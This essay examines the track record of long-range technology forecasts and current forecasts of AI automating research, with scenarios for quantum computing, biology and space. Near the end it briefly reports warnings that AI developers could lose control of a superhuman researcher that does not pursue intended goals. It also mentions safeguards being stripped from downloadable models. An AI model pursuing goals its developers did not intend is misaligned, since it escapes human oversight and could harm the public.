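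AI companies hold most of the evidence on automated research, and they might not publish it, as Anthropic's redactions showed. Governments could require them to report how much of their research still needs people, as they already require banks to report their reserves. But the companies would have to agree on what counts as a research step.

The share of research still done by people would give the earliest warning of a transition. In the 15-year example, it falls to 30% five years before the end and to 12% two years before. Those dates assume that automation continues evenly, so a single reading of 12% would not be enough to show that a transition was two years away. If the share fell to 6% a year later, a transition could be only a year away. If it stayed at 12% for five years, despite better models and strong incentives to automate the rest, the case for a sudden break would be much weaker.

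## How wrong forecasts ten years ahead tend to be

The best guide to the likely error of a forecast for 2036 or 2041 is how older forecasts over similar periods turned out. That record is patchy because few of the forecasters gave probabilities, many wrote too vaguely to be scored, and the predictions people remember are rarely typical.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts score every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that was hard to believe anyone had made. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

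About 45% of the forecasts passed. The share was about 80% in computing and communication, but half or less in each of the other eight fields, which included aerospace and biotechnology. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

Albright thinks computing did better because its equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend that trend. His explanation is plausible, but he came up with it after seeing the scores, and there were only eleven forecasts per field on average. If he is right, the cost of reading DNA should be easier to forecast than the date of the first crewed landing on Mars.

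Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they probably meant a success rate of at least 90%. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept even odds, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour imply a probability of 83%, so they must have thought each innovation on the main list more likely than that. They should therefore have expected more than 83 of the 100 forecasts on that list to succeed, but only about 45 did.

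It is hard to say whether 45 is a good score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same innovations.

### Choosing and marking old forecasts

A scorer can make forecasters look good or bad by choosing which predictions to score. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this by looking for people who had thought fairly carefully about technologies like AI but were not famous for having been right. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

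Arb Research collected as much of their non-fiction as it could find and hired contractors to grade hundreds of predictions. The work took about eight weeks, according to Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, and Arb offered readers $5 for each correction that led it to change an entry. Arb published the grades, so anyone who disagrees with the verdict can check it line by line.

In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu started instead from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked at those whose predictions were old enough to check. He concluded that their record was quite bad overall, and he treats this as evidence against current attempts to predict the distant future. The choice of people could explain much of the disagreement. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were famous mostly for their stories, while futurists become famous for their predictions, and bold predictions attract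 more attention than cautious ones. Neither group is much like a modern panel of specialists who give probabilities.

The results also depend on who scores the forecasts. On his blog Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines writes that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate, and that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% of his own predictions were exactly right and 3% were wrong. Albright's independent panel rated Kahn and Wiener's forecasts much lower. Those forecasts may have been harder to get right, but people who score their own predictions can also interpret vague ones generously.

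Vague wording can make it hard to tell whether a forecast was right. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives two examples from 1964. One was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether it was right depends on how accurate a forecast has to be to count as reliable. The other was that a central data store with "wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. That came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. A forecast that AI will do "most research" by 2036 has the same weakness unless the forecaster defines research and specifies how to measure AI's share of it.

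Precise forecasts can also mislead us about forecasting skill if they were easy to make. In 1980 forecasters expected world population to reach 6.35 billion in 2000, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. The error was about 4%, but someone who had extended the growth rate of the 1970s would have come almost as close. Muehlhauser found that old studies rarely allow this kind of comparison with a simple extrapolation. Most of the forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check their work. He could not find a large study of varied forecasts ten or more years ahead that avoided all of these problems. So the evidence is too weak to say confidently whether such forecasts work.

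### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

One project has since avoided several of these problems. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the scores in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

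The study scored forecasts by Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, experts averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. When experts thought a country more likely than not to declare itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, experts did no better than the other forecasters (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with each additional year ahead as on nuclear weapons.

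The nuclear experts also beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. This is good evidence that forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead can contain real information. But Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and just three countries on the list changed their nuclear status. AI research is much harder to forecast because it is changing quickly and has no long record of similar cases.

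If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over fifteen years and about 41% over 25 years. In the study, most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their estimates by less than this for the longer periods. Anyone who gives a rapid AI transition a 10% chance by 2031 could easily underestimate the chance by 2041 in the same way, although the chance in each five-year period may not stay the same.

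Averaging many people's forecasts helped, most of all at 25 years. The average beat most of the individual forecasters, probably because their random errors partly cancelled out.

### The expected error of a trend

The error of a trend forecast can be calculated. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the past costs of 53 technologies, pretended not to know what came next and made thousands of forecasts. They assumed that the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shocks. If σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the variance of the forecast error is

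σ² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term, *τ*, comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The second term comes from past shocks, which distort the estimated trend. An error in the estimated trend is repeated in every year of the forecast, so this part of the variance grows with the square of *τ*.

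The variance of the error in a ten-year forecast is proportional to 10 + 100/m, where m is the number of yearly changes in the data behind it. This comes to 15 with 20 yearly changes and 43.3 with three, so the variance is almost three times as large with the short series. Transistor costs had a σ of about 0.24 in natural logarithms, which makes an error of one standard deviation a factor of 2.5 with the long series and 4.9 with the short one.

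This comparison is too kind to the short series, because it assumes that the forecaster already knows σ. In practice σ has to come from the same few data points. Farmer and Lafond's full formula for the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance, is

((*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3)) · (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With 20 yearly changes, the extra factor adds only 12%, but with three it requires dividing by zero, so the expected squared error has no finite value. Even then, Student's *t*-distribution, which allows for small samples, can be used to calculate a 95% range.

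| Yearly changes in the data | Error of one standard deviation, σ known | 95% range, σ estimated as 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5-fold | 7-fold either way |
| 3 | 4.9-fold | About 900-fold either way |

With three yearly changes, then, the forecaster knows almost nothing about costs in ten years' time.

Squared errors in the historical data were about twice what the simple model predicts, because a year of fast or slow progress tended to be followed by a similar one. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this widens the 20-year range from 7-fold to about 14-fold. They also left out 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because those had not clearly improved. Someone forecasting in real time would not know which ones to leave out.

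Testing more models helps AI forecasters estimate the size of the shocks, but it doesn't make up for a short history when they estimate the trend. In a random walk, the estimated trend is the total change from the first measurement to the last, divided by the time between them, so thirty models tested over three years give no better an estimate of it than two tested three years apart.

AI's speed also makes it harder to forecast, because the technologies that improved fastest tended to have the largest shocks. DNA sequencing, the fastest, had a σ of 0.83, compared with 0.02 for milk. If AI were as erratic as DNA sequencing, a ten-year forecast based on three yearly changes would be off by a factor of about 240 at one standard deviation, even if the forecaster knew σ. The tests used to measure AI also keep changing, and METR's trend became steeper when METR enlarged its set of tasks.

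Comparing forecasts from several methods may not reveal their errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* found that forecasts based on cumulative production and forecasts based on time usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. If both methods give the same price for launching a kilogram into orbit in 2036, that is only slightly better evidence than one forecast alone.

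### Four months or seven

Recent estimates of how long AI time horizons take to double include about four months and about seven months. The table shows how a one-hour horizon would grow at each rate, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Years ahead | Horizon if it doubles every 4 months | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 working years | 380 hours | 86 |
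| 10 | 540,000 working years | 72 working years | 7,400 |
| 15 | 18 billion working years | 28,000 working years | 640,000 |

The ratios show how little anyone knows about the trend, but they do not mean that AI would change society 640,000 times as much in one case as in the other. Nobody has a task that would take one person 18 billion years, or a way to test whether a machine could do it. A system with a horizon of two years would serve a firm that wants a year's accounts done as well as one with a horizon of two million years. Whichever rate is right, the firm still has to decide to use the system and reorganise its work.

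The disagreement looks much smaller when expressed in dates. For the horizon to grow from one hour to a full working year takes about 11 doublings, which is 3.7 years at the faster rate and 6.4 years at the slower one. Forecasters whose estimates of the horizon in ten years differ 7,400-fold therefore differ by less than three years on when it will reach a working year. The date is more useful to someone planning a school curriculum or a power station, though both dates assume that the doubling time stays constant.

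### How recent AI forecasts have scored

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed AI forecast graded so far. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He adds that the scenario's level of detail made it less likely to come true as written.

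In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). It found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the descriptive ones were on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
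|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on how the writers combined the predictions. They averaged across categories, such as computing and revenue, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The writers were also assessing their own work, though the result was unfavourable to them.

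Two of the marks show how difficult it is to grade a forecast even after one year. One was for coding time horizons, which grew at 1.04 times the pace of the AI Futures Project's central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error. The other was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The project had set its starting estimate too high, because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. After the project lowered that estimate, AI at the end of 2025 seemed to help about as much as the project had originally thought it did at the start of the year. One of the forecasters says in a reply on Second Thoughts that the low mark mostly reflects this revision, not slow progress during the year.

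If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid transition that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the grading covers only one year, and it predates METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

Other forecasters made errors in both directions. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected the best score on the same coding test to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. But they predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, has found that its experts tended to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks.

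Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that people who expected AI to match humans before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. A score below their predictions is therefore weak evidence against their early dates. It is weak because people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI does not think one year of overly high predictions should lead forecasters as a whole to change their views much.

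Some public predictions were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and marks it mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. No model did, but OpenAI claimed a solution to one in 2026. If the proof holds up, the forecaster correctly predicted what AI could do but expected it too soon. A single miss at 60% is also unsurprising, since four in ten such forecasts should fail.

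Technology forecasts have long erred in both directions. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* says they are usually too optimistic, but that computers and mobile phones did better than even some of their inventors expected. In Farmer and Lafond's data, progress more than eleven years ahead also tended to be a little slower than forecast, though few of the technologies had records long enough to test this. A forecaster might reasonably choose a slightly later date for a typical invention, but this adjustment suits computing poorly.

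### Chance, wrong models and choices

The random-walk formula covers only errors due to chance. More years of data reduce these errors, and Tetlock's results suggest that averaging many forecasts does too.

Averaging forecasts does not help if the forecasters share a wrong model, because they all miss in the same direction. For example, according to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. AI forecasters would make a similar mistake if they assumed that extra research effort will keep speeding up technology as it did in the past, when some step in the laboratory cannot go any faster. More data from before that limit applied would make them more confident without making their forecasts more accurate.

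Governments and companies also make choices that can't be predicted from trends. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear power until a series of tests in 1998. Israel had the ability even earlier and has never declared it. A forecaster who understood the physics perfectly could have been wrong by decades about when either country would declare itself a nuclear power.

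AI developers face choices of this kind now. The leading companies could agree to slow down for years, or a government that feared falling behind a rival could speed up development by paying for data centres that investors no longer want to fund. Nobody can estimate the chance of either from a curve of past test scores. Forecasters can at least state which choices they are assuming, by giving one date if the leading developers agree to slow down and another if they do not.

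## Present forecasts for the four fields and how to combine them

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has explicitly forecast when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Other forecasters make different assumptions and often have a different milestone in mind, so their dates are hard to compare.

### What each AI forecast counts

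The AI Futures Project published the newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It covers two milestones. AI becomes a superhuman researcher when a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It becomes "top-expert-dominating" when it is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

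| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is a superhuman researcher | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | The same |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a few set tests, including a conversation test and an old video game | August 2028 | None |
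| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests and can direct a robot to assemble a model car | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
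| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | The same |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, from the research group AI Impacts, takes both its dates from the same survey. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yet the survey's median date for occupations is 69 years later than its median date for tasks. Wording alone can therefore move a date by three times the gap between 2027 and 2050.

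The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 would also be later if it allowed for the chance that AI doesn't reach the milestone before 2100. The experts on its panel gave a median chance of 80% that AI would reach it before then, and 2050 is the median date if it does. Someone who held both views would give a 40% chance of AI reaching it by 2050.

### How one group's dates moved during 2026

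The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecasts for an easier milestone, the automated coder. AI reaches it when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, only three months after their previous forecasts.

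By August the group had three ways to estimate the date, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The last is the simplest. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the date around May 2028. If each doubling took seven months, the date would be early 2029.

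All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. In November, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had put the chance of this happening so soon below 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then reran the model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves the least weight, because it comes from the most extreme runs of a model whose forecast had just proved badly wrong. When the group also required AI's contribution to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later.

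The new forecast also depends on METR's central estimate. If Anthropic's pace rose only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, AI would be making progress only about 1.2 times as fast, no more than the group's figure for May. Another reason for doubt is that extra computing for experiments probably contributed to the speed-up, as Tadepalli (2026) thinks in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*.

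Other forecasters also brought their dates forward in November, though some by less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Paul Christiano, who had expected years of warning from the economy, now sees a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him but notes that most people in AI safety still expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

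### Why the dates are decades apart

Definitions explain little of the gap of about 22 years between the dates forecast by Lifland and colleagues and by the Forecasting Research Institute. Their milestones differ in ways that partly cancel out. The institute's requires less skill, since AI has to beat 90% of professionals rather than match the best, but it is also stricter because it covers every non-physical occupation and most of the panel has to agree that AI has reached it.

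Timing explains some of the remaining gap. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's report. Between April and November, Lifland brought his forecast forward by about three years, even though the November milestone is harder. If the panel brought its forecast forward by as much, its median would still be about 2047. Allowing a generous five more years for pauses, wars and recessions would leave a gap of about 14 years. Most of the gap is therefore real disagreement about how AI will develop.

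Much of that disagreement is about what happens after AI can do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to improve AI so quickly that AI could match experts in nearly everything within months. Tadepalli objects that AI may need data from outside AI research to get good at other work, and that METR's report provides no evidence about how long this would take.

Suppose that getting from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI would take ten years of ordinary progress, and that superhuman researchers work ten times as fast as people. It would then take one year. If half of the ten years was data collection in hospitals, courts and factories that nothing could speed up, it would take five and a half years, so a superhuman researcher at the end of 2027 would lead to top-expert-dominating AI in the middle of 2033.

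The August forecast allowed only slightly for such delays. Brendan Halstead, who thought the model might be missing some slow steps, put at least six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations. Someone who expects the slow steps to take years could accept all of METR's findings at Anthropic and still give a date in the 2040s.

### Forecasts that span several fields

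Few forecasts cover AI, quantum computing, biology and space together, but *Megatrends 2030*, from the engineers' association IEEE, does. Financial Express reports that 166 members of an IEEE group in California's Santa Clara Valley assessed 30 technologies for maturity, chance of success, benefit to humanity and time to adoption. They expected some gene therapies to approach mainstream care within two years, factory robots with a sense of touch in two to five, and clean energy generation in space in about ten.

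The IEEE report stresses that these technologies depend on one another. Robots need AI, for example, and AI needs electricity. But Financial Express gives adoption times that do not vary with the speed of AI, so they cannot show what would happen to medicine or space if AI took over research in 2030. Some of the forecasts are also too broad to be much use. The members expected at least one of four new kinds of computing, including quantum computing, to gain ground within five years, so the forecast could be right even if quantum computing failed completely.

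GESDA, a Swiss foundation that tracks emerging science, consults scientists and describes each field 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. It expects quantum computers to be solving only demonstration problems in five years, to correct errors and simulate simplified materials in ten, and to have millions of qubits in 25. Error correction has arrived earlier than this forecast. Parts of the text may be several years old, since it cites the number of quantum algorithms in 2020, and that would help explain the difference.

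GESDA discusses AI's effect on other fields, including breakthroughs in precision medicine within ten years. But its forecasts are hard to reconcile. It expects AI to outperform people in a wide range of knowledge professions by year ten, which should include much of the work of designing quantum computers, yet its quantum forecast for year 25 does not account for this. GESDA also warns that progress will be impossible to forecast if AI becomes self-improving. That is a good reason to give wide ranges, but planners still have to decide how many laboratories to build.

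### Scenarios instead of probabilities

Planners can also write several detailed futures and test a decision against each, without estimating how likely each one is. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, did this for AI. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could affect important decisions, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could speed up all of AI research at least threefold. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest and consulted outside experts.

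*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the five resulting scenarios, which run to about 2029 and include a plateau, the dominance of a few large companies, rivalry between countries and a rapid takeoff. The plateau has two possible endings, depending on whether an enormous training run succeeds in 2027. If it fails, AI shares collapse, but cheap AI tools keep spreading and most people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows.

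AI shares did fall sharply in November 2026, but AI kept improving. A scenario combines assumptions into a coherent story, but some of them can prove true while others prove false. A government that took the fall in share prices as proof of a plateau would have been wrong.

The five scenarios also do not have a 20% chance each, because the researchers left out futures in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale harm. They considered those futures plausible but less useful to policymakers. Leaving them out is a sensible way to prepare for trouble, but it doesn't help a ministry decide whether to spend ten million or ten billion on preparing.

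### A joint forecast with invented numbers

A joint forecast gives probabilities for combinations of events. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose AI has a 40% chance of being able to replace human researchers by the end of 2036. Suppose also that each of the other fields has one milestone for the end of 2041:

- Chemists use a quantum computer to design a catalyst that factories adopt.
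- New drugs routinely go from first idea to approval in under five years.
- The price of reaching orbit falls below $200 per kilogram.

AI has a 40% chance of being able to replace researchers by 2036. Each milestone has a 60% chance of being reached if it can and a 20% chance if it can't, so the overall chance for each is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36%.

Someone who treated the three milestones as independent would put the chance of all three at 0.36³, or about 5%. But AI affects all of them, so the calculation has to take each case separately:

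P(all three) = 0.4 × 0.6³ + 0.6 × 0.2³ ≈ 9%

P(none) = 0.4 × 0.4³ + 0.6 × 0.8³ ≈ 33%

| Milestones reached by 2041 | With AI as a shared cause | If they were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 26% |
| One | 35% | 44% |
| Two | 23% | 25% |
| All three | 9% | 5% |

The expected number of milestones is 1.08 with or without the shared cause, but the shared cause makes it more likely that all of them are reached and more likely that none are. A government that treated the fields separately would underestimate both chances.

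News from one field should also change the forecasts for the others. If chemists reached the quantum milestone early, the chance that AI could replace researchers by 2036 would rise from 40% to 67%, and the chance of the drug milestone from 36% to 47%. These increases would be unjustified if quantum computing had succeeded for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a better laser.

Raising the AI forecast from 40% to 80% would raise the chance of all three milestones from 9% to 17%, while lowering it to 10% would reduce that chance to 3%. The result also depends on the assumption that AI helps every field equally. If AI raised the chance of cheap launches only from 20% to 30%, the chance of all three would fall from 9% to 5%. The example leaves out other causes that link the fields, such as a long recession, which would hurt all three, and competition for the same engineers, which could let one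 advance at the expense of another.

### Three descriptions of 2031, 2036 and 2041

Counting how many of the three milestones happen is a rough way to sort possible futures. Change is slow if none happens, uneven if one or two happen, and rapid if all three happen. In the invented example, the chances of slow, uneven and rapid change are 33%, 58% and 9%. Each description depends on assumptions that could fail separately.

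In the **slow** scenario, AI keeps getting better at tasks a computer can check, but people still choose the experiments and judge the results. Investors may also have stopped paying for larger data centres, or the leading companies may have agreed to slow down. In 2031 most American firms use AI, usually for small parts of the work, and scientists are running their first calculations on about 100 logical qubits. In 2036 quantum computers help researchers study a few materials, and a new drug still spends about eight years in trials and review. By 2041 astronauts have returned to the Moon and launches are somewhat cheaper. The economy has grown 2% or 3% a year throughout, and AI has changed most office jobs about as gradually as computers did.

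In the **uneven** scenario, AI replaces most researchers in mathematics and software by the early 2030s, but laboratories, factories and regulators speed up much less. In 2031 mathematicians have more correct proofs than they can read, but biologists still have to wait for cells to grow. By 2036 AI has greatly reduced the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048, though engineers still need years to build each new generation of quantum computer. In 2041 a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 may be working. Hospitals are then receiving the first large group of AI-designed drugs, which were designed in about 2033, and thousands more are waiting for trials. Economic growth is perhaps 4% a year. Software companies and their customers have changed far more than hospitals or builders.

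In the **rapid** scenario, AI reaches human parity by the end of 2033, chip production keeps growing, robots learn most manual work within a few years, and regulators accept much shorter trials. In 2031 economic statistics look normal, although AI already does most of the research work at AI companies. If technology takes three years to respond to the extra research, 2036 still looks fairly ordinary outside laboratories and new factories, and the next five years bring roughly 80 years' worth of progress. By 2041 a drug can go from idea to approval in under 18 months. Starship flies thousands of times a year, though a crew that left for Mars in late 2039 is still on its way home. The economy is growing by 20% a year or more.

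If AI instead reached parity at the end of 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think possible, a century of progress would be complete by the middle of 2036 by the same calculation. They also warn that companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher pursue the goals people intend. If they are right, people could lose control of AI in the rapid future, and nobody could then assume that it would cure diseases or build rockets.

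Several signs could help to tell the three futures apart by 2031.

| Field | Slow | Uneven | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | People still choose most training runs | AI chooses them, but improves little at work outside software and mathematics | AI develops a whole new model without human researchers and improves at most kinds of work |
| Quantum computing | The machines promised for 2029 have not arrived | The machines work, but each new generation still takes years | New generations of hardware arrive within months |
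| Synthetic biology | AI-designed drugs fail in trials about as often as others | They succeed more often, but their trials take as long | Trials for several diseases take half as long |
| Space | SpaceX seldom reuses both stages of Starship | Launches get cheaper, but spacecraft take as long to build | Robots build a growing share of rockets and satellites |

A deliberate slowdown would make the signs for AI harder to interpret. If the leading companies had agreed to hold back their models, people might still be choosing the training runs in 2031 even though AI could choose them better. The rapid future could then begin soon after the agreement ended.
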